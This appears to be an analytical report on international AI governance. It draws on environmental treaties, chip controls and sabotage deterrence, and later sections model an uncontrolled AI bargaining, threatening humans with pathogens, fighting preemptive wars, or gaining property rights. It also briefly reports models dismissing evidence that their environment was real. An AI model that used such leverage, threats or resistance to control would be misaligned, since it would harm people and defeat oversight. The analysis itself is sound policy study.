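*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI version of the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. A new International AI Organization would certify countries that enforce minimum safety standards, rather than certifying companies. In one version, a certified country would license anyone who trains a model above about 10^24 FLOP and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips.

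Trade penalties often fail because nobody wants to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that write the trade restrictions into their own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admit that if a few important markets left, others could follow.

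Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than they were to CFCs. A customs officer can find out whether a refrigerator contains a banned gas, but not whether an uncertified model helped to design it. As more companies use AI, the ban would cover almost all goods. Barrett raised the same objection to trade penalties for greenhouse gases.

Export bans on AI chips look stronger than any measure in the ozone treaty, because a country cut off from the chips could not easily make its own, while a country outside the treaty could still make CFCs. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory used with them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors.

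Later proposals concentrate on chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a violator could lose the licences that keep its chips working. This penalty would also apply to chips already sold. Scher and colleagues propose denying chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, then imposing sanctions, and finally disrupting dangerous projects.

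The United States already uses chips as leverage against China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

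The American chip export controls evidently provide leverage, but the United States uses it to compete with China rather than to secure a joint limit. A state could escape the ozone trade ban by joining the treaty. The American controls are not tied to any limit on AI that both countries would accept, so they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and little reason to restrain its models. If China succeeds, cutting off its chip supply will be a weaker threat under a later treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that better verification could help, because exporters who could check how a buyer used its chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

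### Paying for damage abroad

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers whether the main tools of the oil and nuclear liability treaties (strict liability, pooled funds and channelling) could work for AI harm that crosses borders. Under strict liability, victims would not have to show what went wrong inside a system that even its makers cannot fully explain. A pooled fund could pay when nobody can trace an attack, much as the oil fund paid for the *Gulfstream* spill.

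Channelling is the hardest part to copy. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that uses an American open model to build a medical chatbot, and the chatbot gives out false health information. If the law makes the local company pay, it may be too small to cover the claims. If the American developer has to pay, it is liable for a product it did not build and may never have seen. By contrast, a nuclear plant has one operator, usually with large assets, and a tanker has a registered owner.

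Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident". Oil on a beach is easy to recognise as pollution, but biased or false output can spread through many products and do its damage slowly. They would also have to agree on how much liability cover to require. A scheme that demanded as much as the European nuclear conventions could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. The separate Vienna Convention on nuclear liability lets each state set its own ceiling, which leads to arguments over who should pay for harm caused by a careless neighbour.

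Tran also raises the objection that public guarantees would make taxpayers cover the losses of an industry that keeps its profits. And in a race between the United States and China, each government may prefer to leave foreign victims uncompensated rather than burden its own companies.

Tran does not propose a particular scheme. The obstacles seem smallest for moderate losses that victims can measure, such as the cost of repairing hacked computers. Insurers have already begun to sell cover for some chatbot errors, and a levy on large data centres could finance a fund, as the levy on oil imports does. The money would probably run out as quickly after a catastrophe as it did after Fukushima.

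### How much a treaty should cover

The agreements on acid rain and ozone both began with a framework convention, in which states promised to co-operate and left numerical limits to later protocols. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to do the same for AI, one of them with nine possible protocols. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention on ozone, and the Helsinki Protocol came nearly six years after the acid rain convention. If the computing needed for a given AI ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, it falls about sixteenfold over even the shorter of these periods.

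*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes starting with a narrow binding treaty. The treaty would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP whose abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. Shared testing methods and incident reports would be voluntary, and everything else would stay with national governments. Stauffacher's precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra rules only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

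A narrow treaty should be easier to join, but even a short list of dangers is hard to agree on. Stauffacher draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses the same report but includes mass persuasion, which Stauffacher leaves out, and does not list military misuse separately. The proposals differ more on thresholds, since Scher and colleagues would ban training at a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing at which Stauffacher's treaty would begin to apply.

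GCSP may well be right that the major powers increasingly fear the same things, but they may not agree on what to do about them. In June 2026 the US president ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing the most advanced models before release, and the order rejects compulsory licensing.

Stauffacher expects most countries to refuse a binding limit unless they also get access to the technology, for example through shared regional computing and public money for open models. The ozone fund is the obvious comparison, but it paid developing countries to replace a dangerous product with a safer one, whereas access to AI spreads the technology that the treaty is meant to limit. Sharing models may do little harm while they are far below the threshold, but better algorithms will keep making small models more capable.

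The British government is aiming for something broader. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
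- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

As of early December 2026, the compact is a goal with no agreed text. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

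The guardrails are about as general as the 1979 promise to reduce air pollution "as far as possible", and there may be no known way to meet the first one. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

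Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. Many members of the Helsinki Protocol acted domestically before they agreed to the treaty. A treaty that comes first would have to change what governments do, and the acid rain protocols may not have done that.

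### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree on limits might try to stop one another's AI projects directly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such sabotage already exists, and that a state expecting it would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to a decisive lead, its rivals could covertly interfere with its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres.

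None of the governments that suffered from Chernobyl, the Indonesian fires or acid rain attacked the source. The closest precedent in the environmental record for bombing a data centre is Iceland's coastguard cutting the lines of British trawlers. Bombing a data centre would also be a use of force, which international law does not permit as a countermeasure.

The idea is attractive because it needs no court or treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a standoff could arise without explicit coordination, but that early agreements against secret projects may be critical to it. Without them, states cannot trust that their rivals have no hidden programme that would need to be sabotaged.

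Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make a related objection in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain to do terrible damage, but a government may not be able to tell how close a rival's AI project is to a decisive lead, or whether sabotage would delay it for long. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also worry in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war.

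Even if the threat worked, it would do little about ordinary spillovers. It is aimed at a state that gets too far ahead, so it would not deter a careless developer in second place.

### Ozone, acid rain or a race

AI resembles the ozone problem in two ways. A few companies make the essential equipment, and an AI system that escaped human control could endanger the country that built it as much as any other. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus and identifiable alternative technologies among the conditions that let the Montreal Protocol work. Experts still disagree widely about the danger from AI, and no substitute offers the same benefits without that danger.

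The damage that AI systems have already done abroad, or could easily do, is more like acid rain. When a model breaks into a foreign company's computers, the victim bears most of the losses. A country without an AI industry has little to offer the developer's government in return for preventing such harm, just as Norway had little to offer Britain. The comparison is weaker on cost, because properly isolating a test environment is much cheaper than removing sulphur from a power station's smoke.

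Governments seem to worry most that a state limiting its most advanced AI by itself may give a rival an economic and military advantage, and neither comparison includes this risk. A state that cut CFCs or sulphur by itself paid more for refrigeration or electricity, and some of its companies lost business. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, but Scher and colleagues think that if it paused AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

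In the earlier game with two polluting states, a state's restraint lowered its own payoff by 10 and raised both states' payoffs by 6. Suppose a state that continues while its rival stops also gains 20 at the rival's expense.

| This state's choice | If the other limits AI | If the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI | 2 | −24 |
| Do not limit AI | 26 | 0 |

Both states still do better with joint limits than with none. But a trade penalty of 5 was enough to prevent cheating in the pollution game, and the penalty would now have to be more than 24. The threat to end co-operation permanently deterred any state with a discount rate below 50% a year in that game, and now deters only those below about 8%. Even the 8% threshold assumes that the cheat's advantage disappears after a year, because no later punishment can undo an advantage that lasts.

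This is a good reason to think AI is a third kind of problem, harder than either pollutant. It also explains why so many of the proposals focus on verification, since a state that could be sure its rival had stopped would not have to fear falling behind. Even then, the leading state would give something up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement.

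States would also want to be able to withdraw quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the great powers could not switch off one another's chips and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting a state withdraw at four months' notice in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice. The shorter period might persuade a nervous government to join, but it would give the other members little time to respond if that government left.

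The rivalry argument assumes that whoever builds the most advanced AI will be able to control it. If governments believed that the next systems would probably escape control, they would see nothing to gain from building them first, and the problem would again be more like ozone depletion. Each state might still fear that a less worried rival would go ahead. Baker and colleagues think that a near-disaster, or clear experimental evidence of a severe threat, could change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did about nuclear weapons.

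## Actors that share no legal order

Proposals for an AI treaty assume that the parties are governments. A government that refuses to join still has citizens, some trade and a place in international law. An AI system that held resources and answered to no government might have none of these, so a government's reasons for restraint might not apply to it.

### What restraint depended on

When states cut their pollution or paid for it, one or more of six conditions usually helped. The table gives an example of each condition and an assessment of whether it would hold for two neighbours that are harder to deal with.

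| Condition | Example from the record | A hostile state outside the treaty | An AI that answers to no government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to be judged | A river treaty let Argentina sue Uruguay | Rare | It could say it consents, but nobody could hold it to that |
| Law that both sides accept | Canada did not dispute the principle applied at Trail | Usually | It may know the law without accepting it |
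| Harm that runs both ways | CFCs thin the emitter's own ozone layer | Often | Doubtful, since it does not eat or breathe |
| Trade worth keeping | South Korea had car exports to protect | Little, if sanctions have already ended it | Depends on what it needs to buy |
| Measurable damage | Stations in Korea and Japan detected Chinese CFC-11 | Yes, if the pollution drifts | Yes for smoke and heat, much less for software |
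| Losses that money can repair | Oil funds pay fishermen for lost income | Yes | Only for modest losses |

Even hostile states can have reasons to cooperate on transboundary harm. Governments from both sides of the Cold War adopted the 1979 convention on acid rain, and the Soviet Union paid Canada for its fallen satellite two years later. A government that ignores every court may still want to protect its own citizens from harms such as skin cancer, and it can usually use money offered in return for cooperation. But its neighbours may be unable to press it by threatening to stop trade, because a country already under heavy sanctions has little more to lose. They then have to rely on self-help, meaning whatever pressure they can apply themselves. States have traditionally enforced international law this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International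 Law*.

An AI system outside human control would share fewer human weaknesses. Sulphur that kills wheat would not directly harm it, although sulphurous air also corrodes circuit boards, and a data centre needs cooling and a steady supply of electricity. Each side could therefore still inflict some of the same harms on the other, but a pathogen would harm only the human side.

It is also unclear who would make the promise. A state normally remains bound by its treaties when its government changes, but an AI can copy itself, and a copy might not regard an earlier agreement as its own. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies with identical goals that can coordinate amount to a single decision-maker. That would give humans one party to deal with, but it would not help if a later version had different goals.

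### When one side is far stronger

In "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered when law is possible. He assumed that people want to survive, can hurt one another, have limited concern for others, and compete for scarce food and shelter. They are also roughly equal in power, so nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, because "even the strongest must sleep at times". Nearly everyone therefore gains from mutual restraint, and enough people support the rules to coerce the few who break them.

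Hart pointed out that these facts could have been different. If some people were immensely stronger than the rest and needed less sleep, they might gain a lot from aggression and little from restraint. Punishing them would be at least as dangerous as the wrongs it was meant to stop. Weaker people, he thought, could then only put themselves under the protection of stronger ones, "on the best terms they could make". An AI that never sleeps and keeps backup copies of itself closely resembles the stronger people he imagined.

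Hart's real example was relations between states, which have always differed enormously in strength. He thought this was why international law had no organised sanctions and kept away from "vital" issues. He still counted it as law, though of a different kind from domestic law, as Lesser (2014) explains in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*. In *International Law*, Jeremy Waldron finds Hart's treatment of the missing sanctions insightful, but criticises his attempt to apply his theory of secondary rules to states. Secondary rules are the rules for identifying and changing a legal system's other rules.

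The pollution record fits Hart's remark about vital issues fairly well. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere once it could test them underground, and the Soviet Union paid compensation for a satellite crash but not for Chernobyl. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI might accept filters on its power stations but ignore any limit on its supply of chips.

Hart also rejected the idea that a state's only obligations are those it imposes on itself, for instance by treaty. He argued that signing a treaty creates an obligation only if a rule already makes such promises binding, and a promise cannot create that rule. If he was right, humans and an AI could not start a legal order simply by signing an agreement. Both would already have to regard promises as binding, or have some other reason to keep this one.

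David Hume, writing two centuries before Hart, drew a harsher conclusion from inequality. He imagined rational creatures that lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He thought humans ought to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and the creatures would own nothing, keeping their possessions only as long as humans allowed it. For Hume, rules of property exist because they are useful, and between such unequal parties they would not benefit the stronger. He thought this was plainly the position of animals. He also observed that Europeans had been tempted by their superiority over the native peoples of America to abandon justice and even humanity.

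Humans could be either the strong or the weak party in Hume's example. If humans are far stronger than an AI, they can switch it off without its consent, and its spillovers are a matter for the state where it runs. If the AI is far stronger, humans have clean air only if it allows them to. It might still treat them gently, but the way humans treat animals is not an encouraging example. Salib and Goldstein note that factory farming remains legal and common even though many animals can suffer.

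An agreement is most useful when each side can hurt the other and neither is sure of winning, but that balance may not last. If humans expect an AI to become much stronger than they are, they have a reason to attack while they still can, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein discuss this danger as the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

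### Paying an actor that has nothing to lose

In the earlier game between two polluting states, a state gained 6 from cutting its own pollution, and a trade penalty of 5 could keep both states cutting. An AI that does not breathe gets none of that 6 from cleaner air. If it also buys nothing from humans, they have no trade to withhold. Suppose its pollution does 30 in damage to humans and it would lose 10 by stopping.

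| What humans do | AI's result if it cuts | AI's result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut their own pollution, or refuse to | −10 | 0 |
| Offer to pay 12 for a cut | 2 | 0 |
| Threaten an attack that would cost the AI 15 | −10 | −15 |

Human restraint makes no difference to the AI, so a threat to end it is worthless. Only payment or force remains.

A threat of force works only if the AI believes it. Suppose humans could stop the pollution by attacking, but would lose 25 in the process, including the damage from any retaliation. That is less than the 30 they would lose from the pollution, so they have reason to carry out the threat. If they would lose 40 by attacking, they would do better to put up with the pollution, and the AI could work that out and disbelieve the threat.

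Any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off, as in the bargain between the two states on a river. If the damage to humans were only 6, as in the original game, no payment would benefit both sides, because stopping the pollution would cost the AI more than the damage it prevented.

But paying a polluter to stop encourages threats. The upstream state polluted because its factories were useful to it, but an AI that learns humans will pay up to 30 could spend 1 on a plant it has no use for and demand nearly 30 to leave it idle. Similarly, when a UN carbon market paid factories to destroy the greenhouse gas HFC-23, some produced more of it and earned more credits. Humans could refuse to pay for pollution that exists only to extract money, but they would need to know what the AI would have emitted anyway, which the AI knows better than they do.

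Threats also expose a weakness in Christiano's argument that humans can keep their share of influence by copying the AI's strategies, because destruction is hard to copy usefully. If an AI with 1 unit of resources released a pathogen that destroyed about 20 of humans' 99 units, humans could destroy at most 1 unit in return, and the pathogen would not harm the AI. Humans might therefore give the AI many times its own wealth to leave them alone. Christiano discusses this kind of destruction as a way his assumption could fail.

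The threat may be less attractive to the AI than these figures suggest. Humans would still have about 79 units after the attack and a strong reason to spend them on destroying the AI. An AI that wanted to keep what it had might not take that risk. This gives humans some protection against a cautious AI, but little against one that expects them to destroy it anyway.

### Letting AI systems own property

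Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think changing the law could give AI systems something to lose. Current law treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts will support the company. Threatening the AI with further punishment does little to deter it when it already expects to be shut down.

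Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| Humans' choice | If the AI attacks | If the AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The result also depends on the assumption that attacking yields more than defending. If it did not, the two sides might keep the peace without the law.

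A right not to be switched off would probably not solve the problem. Humans would give something up by granting it and could withdraw it later, and the AI would know this. A contract not to attack would also fail, because the victim of a successful attack would no longer be able to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should have the same ordinary rights as companies to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A court could enforce a contract in which humans provide computing power and an AI provides a cure for a cancer. Each such deal is small but benefits both sides, and billions of deals over many years could be worth more than anything either side could seize in a war. Each side would then do best by staying peaceful as long as the other did.

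They also point out that war destroys resources. Suppose it would destroy 20% of them and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI becomes stronger and has a 95% chance of winning, then by the same arithmetic it can expect 76% from war and humans can expect 4%, so both would prefer a peace that leaves humans with anything between 4% and 24%. If the AI could also win while destroying only 1% of resources, the range for humans narrows to roughly 5% to 6%. A deal is still possible, but humans would be much like Hart's weak party, accepting the best terms they can get.

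Property rights would help with spillovers in particular because an AI that owns things can pay damages, and a court can seize its assets if it refuses. Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if it used its wealth to become more able to harm people. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private, since secrecy would make it harder for humans to judge an AI's strength.

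Trade does not reliably stop pollution, though. Singapore's large trade with Indonesia did not prevent the haze, and may have made Singapore more reluctant to complain about it. If an AI supplied most of a country's medicines, people there might likewise not want to sue it for harm it caused.

The proposal also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a tax lawyer earns $1,000 an hour. Her own tax return would take her half an hour, in which she could earn $500, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that was better than humans at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers, so that it could use its scarce computing power for more valuable work.

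That depends on what the AI is short of. Humans need energy to live, but not AI chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. They think a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and be short of chips instead, which is possible but too uncertain to rely on.

Critics could add that property would make AI systems richer and therefore more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that what matters is whether an AI would gain more from winning a war than from continued trade, not whether it could win. They accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would gain more from war, because it would lose nothing by conquering humans and would need nothing from them. Even with trade, war remains a stable outcome in their model, since each side will attack if it expects the other to. The proposal therefore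 looks most useful for AI systems that human courts could still coerce, while the hardest problem comes from systems they could not.

### Whether AI systems would keep property law for themselves

A related argument does not depend on human labour having any value. If there were many AI systems with different goals, they would need property law to deal with one another, and seizing human wealth would weaken the law that protected their own. An older model about to be overtaken by newer ones would have particular reason to avoid setting this precedent. Similarly, human societies seldom rob people over eighty, although it would be easy, perhaps partly because everyone hopes to reach that age.

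Hart's chapter gives a good reason for doubt, because he argued that a legal system must protect enough people to survive but need not protect everyone. Slave-owning societies had property law and treated slaves as property under it. AI systems might similarly exclude humans from legal protection without becoming less secure themselves, especially if they were good at making agreements with one another. The comparison with the elderly is also weak, because old people vote and have children, and the young become old, whereas no AI will become human.

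Humans could keep everything they own and still breathe dirty air, because rules against theft do not limit pollution. That takes separate rules, which tend to cover the problems that affect whoever writes them. AI systems might well want limits on overloading the grid or warming the rivers that cool their data centres, but they would have no need of their own for limits on fumes that damage lungs.

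### AI that follows treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes designing AI agents to carry out their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. The proposal mainly concerns new treaties on AI, but it could extend to environmental ones. If a state told an agent running its power stations to produce as much electricity as possible, the agent would still refuse to exceed a treaty's limit on sulphur emissions. It could also adjust emissions hour by hour, as the operators of the Trail smelter had to.

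AI agents built to refuse instructions that would breach a treaty could help governments that do not trust each other. Monitoring everything a state does with its AI would expose secrets that few governments would be willing to share. If other states could confirm that its agents were built to refuse, they might need to see less. This design might also stop a state from using its agents to look for loopholes, if the agents interpreted the treaty fairly.

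The other states would still have to check that the government had not replaced the certified agent with a more obedient one. The agent would also have to recognise when the treaty applied. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent that thought it was in a simulation might conclude that the sulphur was not real and that the treaty therefore did not apply.

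The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, leaving private ones for later work. It would make the deploying state answerable for what its agents do, and it treats legal personhood for them as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. Salib and Goldstein recommend nearly the opposite, but for AI systems that have stopped obeying their owners. An AI that already ignores its makers will not follow a treaty just because they designed it to. If developers could make an agent follow a treaty in every situation, they would have solved much of the alignment problem, and fewer AI systems would disobey their owners.

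### AI agents that share a lake

In 2024, Piatti and others published GovSim, a simulation that tests how AI agents behave when they share a resource. In it, agents built on language models fish in the same lake. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve the fish, and it cites evidence that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested whether agents would choose to be subject to sanctions. It used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Agents chose between a group whose members could punish one another and a group without punishment. In some of the seven model families tested, agents moved almost unanimously to the group with sanctions and cooperated well. In others, they switched back and forth, stopped cooperating altogether or kept the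 same strategy whatever happened.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own rules. He used eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in groups of five. Each agent needed seven fish a round for twelve rounds. The fish left in the lake doubled after each round, up to a capacity of 100, so a full lake could supply 50 a round indefinitely. Agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that set catch limits, imposed fines or expelled a member. The software enforced any law that a majority voted for.

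The table shows how often a group completed all twelve rounds without anyone starving. An expelled agent did not count as starving.

| Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but each figure came from 40 runs, and the improvement could have been chance after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons he made. Laws did almost nothing when fish were scarce. In the poorest lake, the final catch could feed exactly four agents, so the group needed savings or one fewer member. Agents often proposed expelling someone, but across all three lakes they passed only 1.6% of the laws whose preview named who would be expelled.

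Rehm then asked agents to vote on different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later. Many of the agents that voted for the delayed version described the expulsion in their own words, so they had noticed it.

Giving groups money helped them more than giving them the power to make laws. When Rehm gave groups in the poorest lake a reserve of 100 units, the proportion that survived without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. Nearly all of these groups succeeded because the agents voted to divide the reserve among themselves. Letting agents reason for longer raised survival by the same amount, but those groups succeeded by expelling members.

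The agents' willingness to make sacrifices depended heavily on the wording of a note they read. When fish were scarcest, 91% accepted their own expulsion after reading about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after reading about self-interest. Because one note could change their behaviour this much, the result is poor evidence of how an AI with settled goals of its own would act.

The agents were also equals. They needed the same amount of fish and had one vote each, and none of them could refuse a fine or threaten to poison the lake. The software enforced whatever the majority decided, so the experiment had a higher authority, which sovereign holders lack. A more relevant test would include an agent that needed no fish and could ignore the vote.
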